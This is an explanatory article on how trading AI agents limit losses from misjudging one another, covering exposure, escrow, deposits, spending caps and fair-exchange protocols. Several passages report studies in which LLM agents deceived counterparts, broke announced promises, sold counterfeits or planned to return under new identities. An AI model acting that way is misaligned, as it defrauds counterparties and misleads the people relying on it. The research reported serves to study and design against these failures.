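# How autonomous agents limit their losses when they misjudge one another

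## What an agent can lose by misjudging another agent

An autonomous agent is a program that pursues a goal for a person or a company and chooses its own steps. Most agents in the news run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, but the term is older and also covers simpler software such as trading programs. When two agents trade, delegate work or share information, each acts on estimates of whether the other will deliver, whether it can do the job and how much the deal is worth to it. Some of these estimates will be wrong, and an agent that relies on a wrong one can lose money, work or secrets.

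People also misjudge strangers, and commerce has long dealt with this through contracts, courts and reputations. These work poorly for software agents, because an agent can appear in a minute, trade across a border and disappear before anybody complains. Economists and computer scientists have therefore worked out arrangements that limit the damage from a wrong belief without first correcting it. A buyer can withhold payment until it accepts the delivery. Two agents can split a large deal into small steps or reveal information in stages, and either can put up a deposit or buy insurance.

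### A purchase that neither side wants to begin

Suppose agent B wants a data report and agent S can make one. The work costs S 60, the report is worth 140 to B, and they agree on a price of 100. If both keep to the agreement, each ends up 40 better off.

But one of them has to move first. If B pays first, S can keep the 100 and never do the work. If S delivers first, B can keep the report and not pay. Either act is a *defection*, which means leaving a deal early, or failing to deliver, after receiving something of value.

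| What happens | Result for B | Result for S |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | +40 | +40 |
| B pays first, S keeps the money | −100 | +100 |
| S delivers first, B never pays | +140 | −60 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

Once S has the money, it gains 40 if it delivers the report and 100 if it doesn't. Once B has the report, it gains 40 if it pays and 140 if it doesn't. An agent that cares only about this one deal will therefore defect, and a *counterparty* (the other agent in a deal) that expects this will refuse to go first, so they miss a joint gain of 80. At a shop counter, goods and cash change hands almost simultaneously, which mostly removes the problem. Over a network, one agent has to send first, and nobody can take back a file that someone else has copied.

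B may still pay first if it thinks S is likely enough to deliver. If B puts the chance of delivery at 95%, its expected gain is 0.95 × 140 − 100 = 33, so paying looks sensible. But if the true chance is 50%, the expected gain is 0.5 × 140 − 100 = −30, and B would be paying only because it overestimated S.

### Four kinds of wrong belief

An agent can obviously misjudge another's honesty. If B trusts a dishonest S and pays first, B loses 100. If S trusts a dishonest B and delivers first, S loses 60. This danger already exists with current technology. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), a paper on incentives in agent marketplaces, collects earlier studies in which LLM agents deceived a counterpart under pressure, or tracked its trust and exploited it, when honesty conflicted with their payoff.

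Too much suspicion also causes losses. If B turns away an honest S, each of them forgoes 40. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports both errors. Its agents traded services like car repair, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. When the agents met repeatedly, sellers got away with widespread fraud because buyers seemed to look mostly at the price. In another condition, buyers stayed away even though the prices left sellers with nothing to gain by cheating. The experiments used GPT-5.1, by now an older model, so the rates may have changed. The more useful finding is that the same kind of agent can be too trusting in one market and too wary in another.

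An honest S may also be bad at the job. If a report has gaps, it might be worth only 70 to B, which then loses 30. If it is worthless, B loses 100. B can lose much more than the price if it acts on false figures. S can also misjudge B's competence. A buyer that cannot recognise a good report may reject it and refuse to pay, and S then loses 60. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that LLM agents are prone to fabricate answers and misstate their confidence, and that they struggle most where nobody can check the output quickly. Market reports are often hard to check quickly. They also warn that among unknown agents on the open internet, an agent can no longer tell a mistake from an attack. In one benchmark they cite, based on the party game Werewolf, agents in the deceiving role won 70% of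 games, although the game is roughly balanced among competent human players.

An agent can also misjudge what the deal is worth to the other side, its *valuation*. B cannot see that the report costs S 60. If B guesses 95, a price of 100 seems good, even though S might have accepted 65, and B pays 35 more than it had to. If B guesses too low, it may hold out for a price that S cannot accept, and the deal fails. In both cases B misses a gain but is no worse off than before. A wrong valuation can also cause an outright loss, because agents use valuations to predict behaviour. Suppose B expects S not to cheat because S wants B's future orders. Cheating brings S an extra 60 today (100 in place of 40). B is right if the future orders are worth 80 to S, but if they are worth only 20, S gains by cheating and B loses its 100.

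Finally, an agent can misjudge what its counterparty will do with information. To order the report, B has to say what it wants to know, which may reveal that it plans to bid for a particular building. S could sell that fact to a rival bidder. The damage to B would be unrelated to the price of the report, and a full refund would not repair it. S takes a similar risk if it lets B inspect the report before buying, because B can copy it, decline to pay and perhaps pass it on to other customers. Reid and colleagues list this irreversibility as a separate risk, because once data has reached another organisation, the sender cannot recall it alone, and any remedy is only as fast as the people or legal processes involved.

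### Better beliefs and smaller losses

B can learn more about S by checking who operates it, asking for credentials and looking up how it treated earlier buyers. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) places identity and authorisation checks before payment, and verification and reputation checks after it. If such checks bring B's estimate down from 95% to the true 50%, B declines the deal and avoids an expected loss of 30.

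Reputations also have known weaknesses. Reid and colleagues note that without persistent identities, an agent can return under a new identity. They also describe *last-mile betrayal*, in which an agent behaves well over many dealings and defects when the stakes are highest. The agent's record is then accurate, but the prediction based on it is still wrong. For example, a hundred honest sales at a price of 1 are weak evidence that an agent will be honest in a sale at 100.

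The other response is to reduce how much depends on B's belief without changing it. *Quantifying Trust* (2026), which proposes a standard for settling payments to AI agents, makes a similar distinction between safeguards inside the model, which lower the probability of failure, and safeguards at settlement, which determine what happens to payment and compensation when failure remains possible.

For this second approach, B needs to know its *exposure*, the most it can lose at a given moment if the counterparty stops cooperating or acts against it. Counting only money, B's exposure is 0 before it pays, 100 from payment until delivery, and 0 again once it has a good report. If S goes first instead, S's exposure is 60 from the time it finishes the work until B pays. Exposure doesn't depend on how likely the loss is, so B's exposure after paying is 100 however trustworthy S is.

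A *loss bound* is a limit on exposure that holds whatever the agent believes about its counterparty, given stated assumptions about the mechanism. A crude one is already in wide use. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that developers load an agent's wallet with stablecoins (digital coins, most of which track the dollar) and let it spend without asking a person to approve each purchase. If the wallet holds 100, the agent can lose at most 100 in payments. This assumes that the agent cannot borrow and that no thief has access to a second account. The bound also covers only money, so an agent with an empty wallet can still give away its owner's plans.

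Two agents usually need outside help to get tighter loss bounds. A *third party* is an agent, institution or program that both sides rely on, such as one that holds B's payment in escrow until the report arrives. A *deposit* is money that an agent puts up in advance and forfeits if it breaks the agreement. Even with these protections, agents still benefit from knowing their counterparties. A buyer with a loss bound of 100 that keeps choosing bad sellers can lose 100 each time, so Reid and colleagues recommend both verification thresholds and exposure limits for dealings with unknown agents.

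### When keeping the agreement is the best choice

Much of the theory is about whether keeping an agreement is in an agent's own interest. It uses two standards, one stronger than the other. Both come from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, and the example illustrates both.

We can analyse the bare deal, in which B pays first, by starting from the last move. S makes that move and prefers 100 to 40, so it keeps the money. B foresees this and does not pay.

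Now suppose S places a deposit of 70 with a reliable third party, which gives it to B if S fails to deliver. Once B has paid, S can earn 40 by delivering, or 100 − 70 = 30 by keeping the payment and losing the deposit. S does better by delivering, so B, foreseeing this, pays. The plan "B pays, S delivers" is now a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, meaning that at every step, the agent whose turn it is does best by following the agreement, provided the other also follows it from there on. A "subgame" is whatever remains of the deal from a given point, and the condition must hold in every subgame, including those the agents do not expect to reach.

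B's decision still depends on what it believes about S. If S fails to deliver, B gets back 70 of its 100 and loses 30. This could easily happen if B is wrong about S's costs. Suppose S has to spend 80 to make the report, not 60. S then earns 20 by delivering and 30 by keeping the money, so the equilibrium that B was counting on does not exist.

With the deposit raised to 100, B gains 40 if S delivers, and collects the deposit and breaks even if S does not. Refusing to pay would bring B 0 either way, so paying is B's *dominant strategy*, meaning that it is never worse than refusing, whatever S does, and sometimes better. B no longer needs to judge S's honesty or costs, or whether S acts rationally. B must still be right about the third party and about the rule that decides what counts as a delivery, because the deposit would not protect B if a worthless file passed for a report.

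Protecting one side often exposes the other to loss. Here, S gives up control of its deposit of 100 for the length of the deal, and if the third party wrongly rules that S failed, S loses the deposit after doing the work.

### From vanishing programs to agents with wallets

Sandholm and Lesser (1995), in *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*, asked how self-interested software agents could trade without relying on the law to bind them. Two agents might operate under different laws, courts might apply those laws unevenly, and an agent could vanish. They proposed dividing the exchange so that each side always gains more by staying than by leaving. Sandholm (1997), in *Unenforced E-commerce transactions*, offered the method for online trade between parties who cannot identify each other or have no practical way to sue. Sandholm and Wang (2002),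 in *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design*, put this method and others, including reputation, into one framework and asked which exchanges can be safe with or without a third party.

Cryptographers had studied the same problem separately. *Fair Secure Two-Party Computation* credits Blum with introducing it, and the early work dealt with coin tosses and swaps of secret bits between people who distrust each other. Schunter (2000), in *Optimistic Fair Exchange*, gives the standard idea that a participant in a fair exchange reveals its item only if it receives the expected item in return. "Optimistic" protocols call on a third party only when someone cheats or disagrees. *Fairness in Electronic Commerce*, which takes this approach, distinguishes strong fairness, which holds during the exchange, from weak fairness, where the injured side gets enough evidence to win a dispute later.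 The difference matters a good deal for autonomous agents, because evidence is of little use against an agent that nobody can find.

Sandholm and Lesser assume that agents follow their own interest, and their design makes cooperation serve that interest. Cryptographers generally assume that a cheat might do anything within its computing power, whether or not it profits.

The question has come back because LLM agents now pay and hire one another. The most visible channel is x402, a protocol that makes payment part of a web request. The agent asks for a resource, the server replies with a price, and the agent asks again with a signed payment authorisation. The buyer therefore commits its money before it sees what it has bought. Grigera Naón reports that Base, a blockchain incubated by the crypto exchange Coinbase, had carried about 1,500 x402 payments by mid-2025 and more than 138 million by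 the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% of them were for under 10 cents.

Those counts greatly overstate trade between agents. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, found $52.7 million in x402 settlements across three blockchains since May 2025. After Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with hardly any buyers, $25.6 million remained. Only 0.6% to 7.5% of that, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents, though Hodge concedes that the tests may miss agents that do one job and pay one seller. The market is still small, but the payment system works, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, lists the separation of payment from service among the field's main unsolved challenges.

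The legal gap that Sandholm and Lesser described also remains. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that nobody can sue an agent or compel it to testify, and that termination is the only real consequence it faces for breaking a contract. The argument is weaker where the agent's owner is known, because a wronged buyer might still sue that person or company, but on x402 the owner is often unknown. Hodge notes that registries let people declare which agents are theirs, but the declarations are voluntary and unverified, and most participants do not make them. Even if the owner were known, hardly anyone would go to court over a purchase of under 10 cents.

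## Working out the exposure and whether protection is worth its price

B can work out its exposure at each moment of the deal by adding up what it has handed over and cannot get back, then subtracting the value of what it has received and could keep if the deal stopped there. If the result is positive, that is B's exposure. Otherwise, its exposure is zero. B's loss bound is the highest exposure it could reach at any point in the deal, whatever S does.

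Suppose B agrees to pay 50 in advance and 50 after delivery.

| Moment | B's exposure | S's exposure |
|---|---|---|
| B has paid 50 | 50 | 0 |
| S has spent 60 on the report | 50 | 10 |
| S has delivered a good report | 0 | 10 |
| B has paid the other 50 | 0 | 0 |

B can lose at most 50 and S at most 10. If B paid everything in advance, it could lose 100, and if B paid only afterwards, S could lose 60. Each unit B adds to the advance, up to 60, reduces S's exposure by one unit. An advance of 60 covers S's costs, so a larger one only increases what B can lose.

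Half a report may be useless to B, so B should value it at what that half is worth by itself, not at half the price. Money that a third party holds for B does not count as handed over, as long as B is sure to get it back if S fails.

B could lose more if S sends invented figures than if S disappears. If B relies on those figures to invest 500 in a building that turns out to be worthless, it loses 600, which is the investment plus the payment of 100. No rule about the payment protects the other 500, so B has to limit that loss itself, for instance by checking the main figures before it invests.

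### When escrow is worth its fee

Suppose B pays the full 100 in advance and believes that S delivers with probability 0.9. B then expects to gain 0.9 × 140 − 100 = 26, but if the true probability is 0.5, B loses 30 on average.

B could instead pay through an escrow that charges it a fee of 2 whether or not S delivers. If the escrow works perfectly and S delivers with probability 0.5, B's expected gain is 0.5 × 40 − 2 = 18, and the most B can lose is the fee.

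| True probability of delivery | B pays in advance | B uses escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| 0.98 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| 0.9 | 26 | 34 |
| 0.5 | −30 | 18 |
| Worst case | −100 | −2 |

To find the break-even in general, let *V* be the value of the report to B, *P* the price, *f* the fee and *p* the probability of delivery. Paying in advance brings *pV* − *P* on average, and escrow brings *p*(*V* − *P*) − *f*. Escrow is ahead by (1 − *p*)*P* − *f*, so it is the better choice whenever

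*p* < 1 − *f*/*P*,

which is 0.98 here. The value of the report has dropped out, because escrow saves B's payment when S fails but cannot produce the missing report. The size of the deal matters a great deal, though. On a purchase of 10, the same fee of 2 puts the break-even at 0.8, and on a purchase of 2 escrow is never worth it.

Escrow also changes which deals B should enter. Braynov and Pavlov (2007), in *Auctions with Untrustworthy Bidders*, distinguish an agent's actual trustworthiness, the true probability that it performs, from its perceived trustworthiness, the probability the other side believes. An agent takes part only if perceived trustworthiness exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 100/140 (about 0.71) when B pays in advance and 2/40 (0.05) with escrow. An estimate can therefore be far off and still lead B to the right decision.

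B wastes at most 2 by paying for escrow it did not need, but skipping escrow it did need can leave it up to 98 worse off. B should therefore be slow to rely on a high estimate of S's reliability. If B is 90% sure that S delivers with probability 0.99, but sees a 10% chance that the figure is really 0.5, the overall probability of delivery is 0.941, and escrow is the better choice.

This calculation assumes that B cares only about average results, that S asks the same price with or without escrow, and that a failed delivery leaves B with nothing worse than no report. It also treats the probability of delivery as fixed, although escrow may well raise it, since a dishonest S can no longer gain by keeping the money without delivering. Escrow doesn't make an incompetent S more likely to deliver. The fee should include any cost of delay or locked-up money.

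The least reliable assumption is that the escrow works perfectly. Suppose the third party wrongly releases the payment in one out of five failed deals. The break-even falls only from 0.98 to 0.975, but B's worst-case loss rises from 2 to 102. An unreliable escrow can therefore be worth its price on average without usefully limiting B's loss.

B can compare other protections in the same way. Burnett, Norman and Sycara, in *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, model an agent that can delegate a task on trust alone, pay to monitor the work, offer incentives tied to the result or to reputation, or not delegate at all. The agent picks the option with the highest expected value. Monitoring also gives it information about its counterparty, and in their model monitoring is worth buying only if it costs less than the expected value of that information in the next deal. They also describe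 how, when risks are high and trust is low, agents across a whole system can stop dealing with one another, so none of them gathers the evidence that would raise trust. If B puts S's reliability at 0.6 when the true figure is 0.95, it will not pay in advance and so will not discover its mistake, but it can find out by spending 2 on escrow.

### What wrong estimates cost a market

Braynov and Sandholm (2002), in *Contracting With Uncertain Level Of Trust*, prove that a market where agents trust one another exactly as much as each deserves is as efficient as one where everybody is fully trustworthy. They model a negotiation between a buyer and a seller who is unsure how trustworthy the buyer is. Total welfare, the amount of trade and both agents' own results are highest when the seller's trust equals the buyer's actual trustworthiness. Distrust can reduce efficiency significantly.

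In the running example, suppose S delivers first and B pays only four times out of five, perhaps because its account is sometimes empty. If S knows this, it can charge 125 and receive 100 on average. Both agents then expect to gain 40, as they would if B always paid a price of 100. But if S believes that B pays only three times in ten, it needs a price of 200 just to cover its costs. B would then expect to pay 160 for something worth 140, so it declines, and each agent misses out on a gain of 40.

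Advance payment can solve this problem. At a price of 100, an advance of 43 is enough for the distrustful S to cover its costs on average, because that part of its income no longer depends on what it believes about B. Braynov and Sandholm prove that contracts with advance payment maximise both welfare and the amount of trade. They also construct a contract under which agents gain nothing by lying about their own trustworthiness. The advance exposes B to a loss of 43, so it addresses doubts about the buyer but doesn't help if the seller is the one likely to cheat.

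Braynov and Pavlov study that opposite case, an auction in which the buyer pays first and cannot tell which sellers will deliver. A buyer that protects itself by assuming the worst of every bidder ends up comparing only prices. This favours careless sellers because being reliable costs money. A careful seller might need 60 to make the report where a careless one needs 20, so the careless seller can always bid a little lower. If the gap between the two types is large enough, only untrustworthy sellers win. The same happens if the buyer assumes that every bidder is of average trustworthiness.

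### How well AI agents judge their counterparties

An agent that knew its counterparties well could rely on its estimates and buy protection only below the break-even point. Researchers have tested LLM agents' judgement mostly with the *trust game*. One player starts with $10 and sends some of it to a second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to give back.

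In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) measured how much 20 models expect the second player to return. They showed a model five past exchanges and asked it to predict the share returned, then generated five new exchanges from that prediction. They repeated this 30 times, until the answers reflected the model's own expectations and not the starting data. In experiments with people, the second player returns 37.2% of the tripled amount on average. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human pattern, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected lower returns. Because the money triples, the sender breaks even when one third is returned. The human average is barely above that, so a small error in the estimate can change whether it makes sense to send anything.

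Estimates can also depend on things unrelated to the counterparty. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained one copy of the model Qwen3-32B on invented documents describing users of AI assistants as mostly wanting to help others, and another on documents describing them as mostly wanting to exploit others. Both versions then played the trust game with the same information about the other player. After three exchanges in which that player had returned little, both sent nothing. After ten such exchanges, the version trained on benign documents sent $4.30 and the other almost nothing, so seven more bad exchanges made the benign version more generous. The version trained on hostile documents sent $7.19 to a random device with the same bad record, which suggests that it was reacting to people and not just to the odds. After ten good exchanges, it sent $7.30 to a person but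 $3.70 to someone described as a user of AI assistants. A second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, also sent strangers less after training on the hostile documents ($1.10 against $3.40), though some of the finer patterns did not recur.

Watching what an agent does is a better way to gauge its trust in another agent than asking it. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 a psychological questionnaire, an investment game and a test of how easily another agent could persuade them. Stated trust had either little correlation with behaviour or a strong negative one. Building rapport, in some cases through just three rounds of friendly conversation, made the agents significantly easier to persuade with the same arguments.

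*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured trust by how much agents spent on checking one another's work. Four agents had to assemble a password, and each could spend a coin to check a part that another had solved. A wrong password killed whoever submitted it, but if nobody submitted one, the game eliminated an agent at random. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script. When the scripted agent was always right, four of the six models checked roughly 60–85% less than copies that had no memory of earlier games. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, made 1.3 checks per game instead of 4.9. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely checked less, making 5.7 instead of 6.2. It did worst in every scenario that included failures, and 99% of its deaths were random eliminations after nobody submitted a password.

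Most of these models do learn from a counterparty's record, but they can learn the wrong lesson from it. After two failures in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57% of its checks at the partner that failed. When the same two failures came far apart, it directed 24% of its checks there, about the same as for a partner that never failed, so a cheat that spaces out its defections would attract less suspicion.

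Trust in announcements can be expensive too. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round an agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do and then acted. GPT-5.2 broke its word 96.7% of the time in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but 15.3% of the time in one where the group's reward depended on its least diligent member. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 61.9% across the games, and Llama-4-Maverick from 10.2% to 98.6%. So an agent's honesty in one kind of deal is weak evidence about another kind. (Not every broken promise did harm. In the restaurant game, groups of Llama agents tended to announce expensive meals and order cheap ones.)

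The losses came when the researchers mixed different models in the same group. A single Llama agent acted as if the others meant what they announced, and ordered cheaply when they promised to do so. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 per round while they earned 2.62. The gap was present from the first round through the tenth, and letting Llama speak last made things slightly worse. Gaps this large occurred mostly in the restaurant game, where an agent that orders cheaply helps pay for the others' meals.

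Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems, and the same caution applies to all of these experiments. The money was imaginary, the rules set out every payoff, most of the agents could not walk away or find another partner, and the models are now older ones. B cannot use the numbers to work out how often a real S will deliver. But the experiments can vary one detail at a time, and they show that a label, a friendly chat or the spacing of failures can change how much an agent risks. If a slightly different description of S could lower B's estimate from 0.9 to 0.7, B should not stake 100 on that estimate.

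*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market that comes closer to a real purchase. Sellers knew the quality of their goods, while buyers saw only the advertised quality and the seller's ratings. GPT-4o played both roles. A seller earned $4 by honestly selling a good product and $6 by passing off a bad one as good, in which case the buyer lost $4. With ratings alone, about 46 of 357 transactions per run were counterfeit. In a second version, sellers could back a claim with an $8 deposit, which they forfeited if a buyer successfully challenged it. Counterfeits fell to 14 of about 462 transactions, and the buyers' total gain rose from 776 to 1,485. Each version had only five runs, and the deposit barely reduced counterfeits when the researchers told sellers that they were in a price war. Still, the buyers ran on the same model in both versions,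 so most of the improvement came from the rules rather than from buyers judging sellers better.

### Spending caps and limits for each counterparty

The simplest way to limit B's losses is a spending cap, like that of a prepaid wallet, which B's owner can set for a day or a whole task. The cap works regardless of how B judges S. It should be enforced by the wallet or the payment service, where B cannot raise it. Otherwise a persuasive counterparty could talk B into raising it, and tests of agents by Buyl and colleagues suggest that this might not be very hard.

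If B's only limit is a cap of 100, it can still lose all 100 to one seller. A limit for each counterparty prevents this. If B never lets a single seller owe it more than 10, a dishonest seller can take at most 10 before B notices and stops.

B could set a different limit for each seller, depending on how much it trusts them. Despotovic and Aberer, in *Trust-Aware Delivery of Composite Goods*, derive one for goods that a seller can deliver in parts. Let *G* be B's gain from the completed deal, *U* the smallest expected gain B will accept and *p* the probability that S is honest. Where B has to take a risk, the next item should be worth no more to B than

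(*G* − *U*)/(1 − *p*).

In the example, *G* is 40. If B requires an expected gain of 20 and estimates S at 0.9, the limit is 200, so B can pay in advance for the whole report, which is worth 140. If B estimates S at 0.8, the limit is 100 and B cannot prepay the full amount. At 0.99, the limit is 2,000. Because an error of a few percentage points can multiply the limit by ten when S is close to 1, B also needs a fixed cap on the limit this formula gives.

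A seller can also exploit limits that grow with experience by cheating repeatedly. Salehi-Abari and White, in *The Relationship of Trust, Demand, and Utility*, give the example of a baker who orders 20 kg of flour a day from a new mill, doubles the order after ten good deliveries and cuts it to 30 kg after a bad one. They then simulated such buyers dealing with a seller that behaves well a fixed number of times, cheats once and starts again. With four of the five trust-updating methods they tested, the buyer kept dealing with the cheat. A limit on what S can owe at any one time still lets B's losses build up over a year. To cap them, B also has to add up its past losses to each seller and stop dealing with that seller at a fixed total.

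Even a running total fails if B cannot tell who is behind the sellers. Suppose one owner runs ten agents under ten names. If each takes 10 from B and disappears, B loses 100 while keeping to its limit every time. Small deals make this easier, since few buyers would investigate a loss of 10. Lei and colleagues did not test such an attack, but when they questioned sellers in the market that had only ratings, 63.4% showed an intention to return under a new identity after damaging their reputation.

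The overall cap still holds in this case, because it doesn't depend on who receives the money. B can limit its exposure further by treating all sellers with unknown owners as one counterparty and letting them owe B, say, 20 between them. But a cheat can then use up the allowance and shut out honest newcomers. Alternatively, B can keep the limit for each seller below the cost of a new identity. If it costs 5 to set up a convincing seller, an owner who can steal only 4 with each one loses money. If a new identity is free, no limit above zero makes cheating unprofitable.

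Caps suit purchases of a few cents, where any escrow fee might exceed the price, but they do not suit the data report. A limit of 10 stops B from paying 100 in advance. This protects B from S, but B gives up an expected gain of 26 if S delivers nine times out of ten. To buy the report safely, B needs an arrangement that lowers its exposure without shrinking the purchase.

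## Choosing between direct exchange and a third party

Two agents can try to protect a deal themselves or bring in a third party. To determine which will work, Sandholm and Wang model an exchange as a series of states. Each state records what each agent possesses and can use, and what it holds but can only pass on. An agent can exit at any state with whatever it has. The exchange is *safe* if neither agent ever does better by exiting. Safety has a weaker sense, in which keeping the agreement is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and a stronger sense, in which it is a dominant strategy.

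### Direct exchange and the last move

Suppose B and S will never deal again, have no third party and can leave at no cost. The agent that makes the last transfer has already received everything it was promised, so it would only lose by handing over its own item. The other agent foresees this and refuses to make the transfer before it, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier transfer. Changing the order or adding steps doesn't help, since some transfer must still be the last. Sandholm and Wang conclude that some exchanges have no safe mechanism under these conditions.

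A direct exchange can still work if it includes an item that its holder can give away but not use. In *Fair Exchange*, Torabi Dashti and Mauw describe a taxi passenger who tears a €100 note in two and gives the driver one half before the ride and the other on arrival. B could pay S the same way. Tearing a note for 100 costs B the full 100 whether or not it finishes the deal, so B gains nothing by keeping its half once the report arrives. S delivers the report because its half is worthless without B's.

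This equilibrium is fragile because B is indifferent about the last step. If sending the second half costs B even 0.01, B prefers to stop, S foresees that, and there is no deal. B might also demand 30 from S in return for the missing half. The torn note doesn't lower either party's exposure. B loses 100 if S takes the first half and does nothing, and S loses 60 if B keeps the second half.

A finished report can serve the same purpose as the torn note if nobody but B has a use for it. S has already spent the 60, so it gains nothing by withholding the report. But B has to be sure the report exists before it pays, and a rival of B's might pay S to withhold it.

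The more general remedy is to make leaving expensive. An agent's *exit cost* is what it loses by defecting, such as a deposit, a penalty or future business. At any point in the deal, let *L* be what an agent ends up with if it leaves (before counting the exit cost), *K* what it ends up with if both sides keep to the agreement from there, and *c* its exit cost. The exchange is safe in the weaker sense if

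*L* − *c* ≤ *K*

for each agent at every point where it could leave. If B pays first, S can leave with 100 or finish with 40, so its exit cost must be at least 60. If S delivers first, B can leave with 140 or finish with 40, so its exit cost must be at least 100. The agents can therefore manage with a smaller exit cost if B goes first. Somebody has to hold a deposit, however, so a truly direct exchange has to depend on future orders or reputation, and B may be wrong about how much S values either.

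### What cryptographers have proved

Cryptographers found a similar limit on direct exchange, in an argument that Torabi Dashti and Mauw trace to Even and Yacobi in 1980 and, independently, Rabin in 1981. When two agents swap secrets by sending messages in turn, one of them must be the first to receive enough information to work out the other's secret. That agent can then stop replying before the other can work out its secret. The argument holds even if the network delivers every message on time.

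Pagnia and Gärtner showed in 1999 that fair exchange can fail even when nobody cheats. They assumed that messages can take any length of time and that a computer may crash. They proved that any method for fair exchange under these conditions would also solve the *consensus* problem, in which separate computers have to settle on one value. Earlier work had shown that consensus is impossible under the same conditions. The difficulty is that B cannot tell a crashed S from a slow one, so any deadline it sets is a guess, and it may give up on a deal that S is about to complete.

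Reliable timing would remove this obstacle, but not the need for trust. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that when participants may be malicious, fair exchange requires an identified participant that all the others trust beforehand, even if messages arrive on time. Other results rely on trust in a group rather than in one identified participant. Torabi Dashti and Mauw note that a group can carry out a fair exchange without knowing which members are malicious, if all members can contact one another directly and fewer than a third are malicious. Two agents on their own can't meet that condition if one of them is malicious, because that agent makes up half the group.

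Extra messages can make a direct exchange fairer, but not perfectly fair. Cleve proved in 1986 that when two computers that distrust each other toss a coin over a network in *r* rounds, one of them can shift the odds by at least an amount proportional to 1/*r*. Going from ten rounds to a hundred makes that minimum ten times smaller, but no finite number of rounds removes it. Protocols that release a secret a few bits at a time also use extra messages to limit the advantage either side can gain. *Fairness in Electronic Commerce* objects that they need a great many messages and assume that both sides have about equal computing power. If the exchange stops early, an agent with a data centre can guess the missing bits long before an agent with less computing power can.

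### A third party in every deal

A third party is *online* if it takes part in every deal. In the simplest version, both agents send it their items, and it either swaps them or abandons the exchange if one is missing or wrong. For the data report, B would first deposit 100 with the third party, and S would start work only after the deposit arrived.

If the service is free and reliable, B either gains 40 or gets its money back, so it never does worse than by staying out. S is sure to gain 40 if it delivers. Keeping the agreement is then a dominant strategy for both. In Sandholm and Wang's model, this result requires the cost of each action to be low. With the escrow fee of 2, for instance, B has reason to take part only if it believes that S delivers at least one time in twenty.

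Fees also let one agent harm another by making it pay for an exchange that never takes place. On a public blockchain, a program can act as the third party, but somebody has to pay to set up the exchange. *Formalizing Cost Fairness for Two-Party Exchange Protocols using Game Theory* (Lohr, Skiba and colleagues, 2022) proves that if one side has to do this and the other can leave at any time, no protocol can be fair about costs. When the first agent pays, the other has not yet put up any money that could compensate it. In FairSwap, a protocol for selling data on the Ethereum blockchain, opening one exchange cost the seller about $349 in December 2021. A hostile buyer could ask for an exchange, disappear and come back under another name. If the buyer opens the exchange instead, it runs the same risk with the seller. Fees vary widely between blockchains and over time, but the theorem applies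 wherever they are too large to ignore.

Both agents also depend on the third party. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in another survey, *Fair Exchange*, say that the agents need to know what procedure it follows and that it must eventually answer every request, so it has to keep its records through a crash. *Fairness in Electronic Commerce* points out that few institutions can earn this much trust, and that the fewer there are, the more likely each is to become a bottleneck.

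### A third party that acts only after a failure

An *offline* third party costs nothing unless a deal ends in a dispute. If one deal in fifty does, and each dispute costs 30 to settle, the average cost is 0.6 per deal, compared with 2 for the escrow.

Asokan, Schunter and Waidner worked out detailed protocols of this kind in the 1990s. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner then presented one for exchanging signatures that represent something of value, such as an electronic cheque, and noted that it could also handle encrypted data. Torabi Dashti and Mauw describe the usual structure, in which both agents commit themselves before either hands anything over. Applied to the data report, it would look like this:

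1. B signs a cheque for 100 and sends it in encrypted form. Only the third party can decrypt it, but S can check a mathematical proof that it contains a valid cheque.
2. S sends the encrypted report, along with the key to it, which only the third party can decrypt.
3. B sends S the cheque itself.
4. S sends B the key itself.

If S doesn't answer the first message, B asks the third party to cancel the deal. If either agent stops after step 2, the other shows the messages so far to the third party, which releases the cheque to S and the key to B. The third party's first decision is final, so B cannot cancel the deal and then ask for the key.

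Either agent can thus end the deal without the other's help. *Fairness in Electronic Commerce* explains that in earlier versions, only the agent that had sent its item first could call in the third party, and the other had to wait for a fixed deadline. If the deadline was short, it could expire before the first agent had time to complain, but a longer one meant the second agent had to wait longer to learn the outcome. The newer protocols avoid this problem, but the third party has to keep a record of every disputed deal more or less indefinitely. Otherwise it might cancel a deal for B and later complete it for S. In some versions, an agent harmed by such contradictory decisions can use the third party's signatures to prove to a court that it made both.

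These protocols depend on what the agents are exchanging. The cheque is *generatable*, meaning the third party can produce it if B refuses to. The key to the report is only *weakly generatable*, because S may have encrypted a useless key in step 2. In that case, the third party can prove that S cheated, but it can't produce the report.

It also helps if an item is *revocable*, meaning that the third party can cancel it after delivery. For example, if B pays by card and the report never arrives, the card company can reverse the payment (a chargeback). Pagnia and colleagues recommend that the owner of a revocable item go first and the owner of a generatable item wait, so here B pays before S delivers.

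Many payments can be reversed only for a few weeks, so B has to complain in time. B must not be able to reverse the payment by itself, or it could keep both the report and the money. The card company therefore has to decide whether S delivered, and if it believes a false complaint, S loses the 60 it spent.

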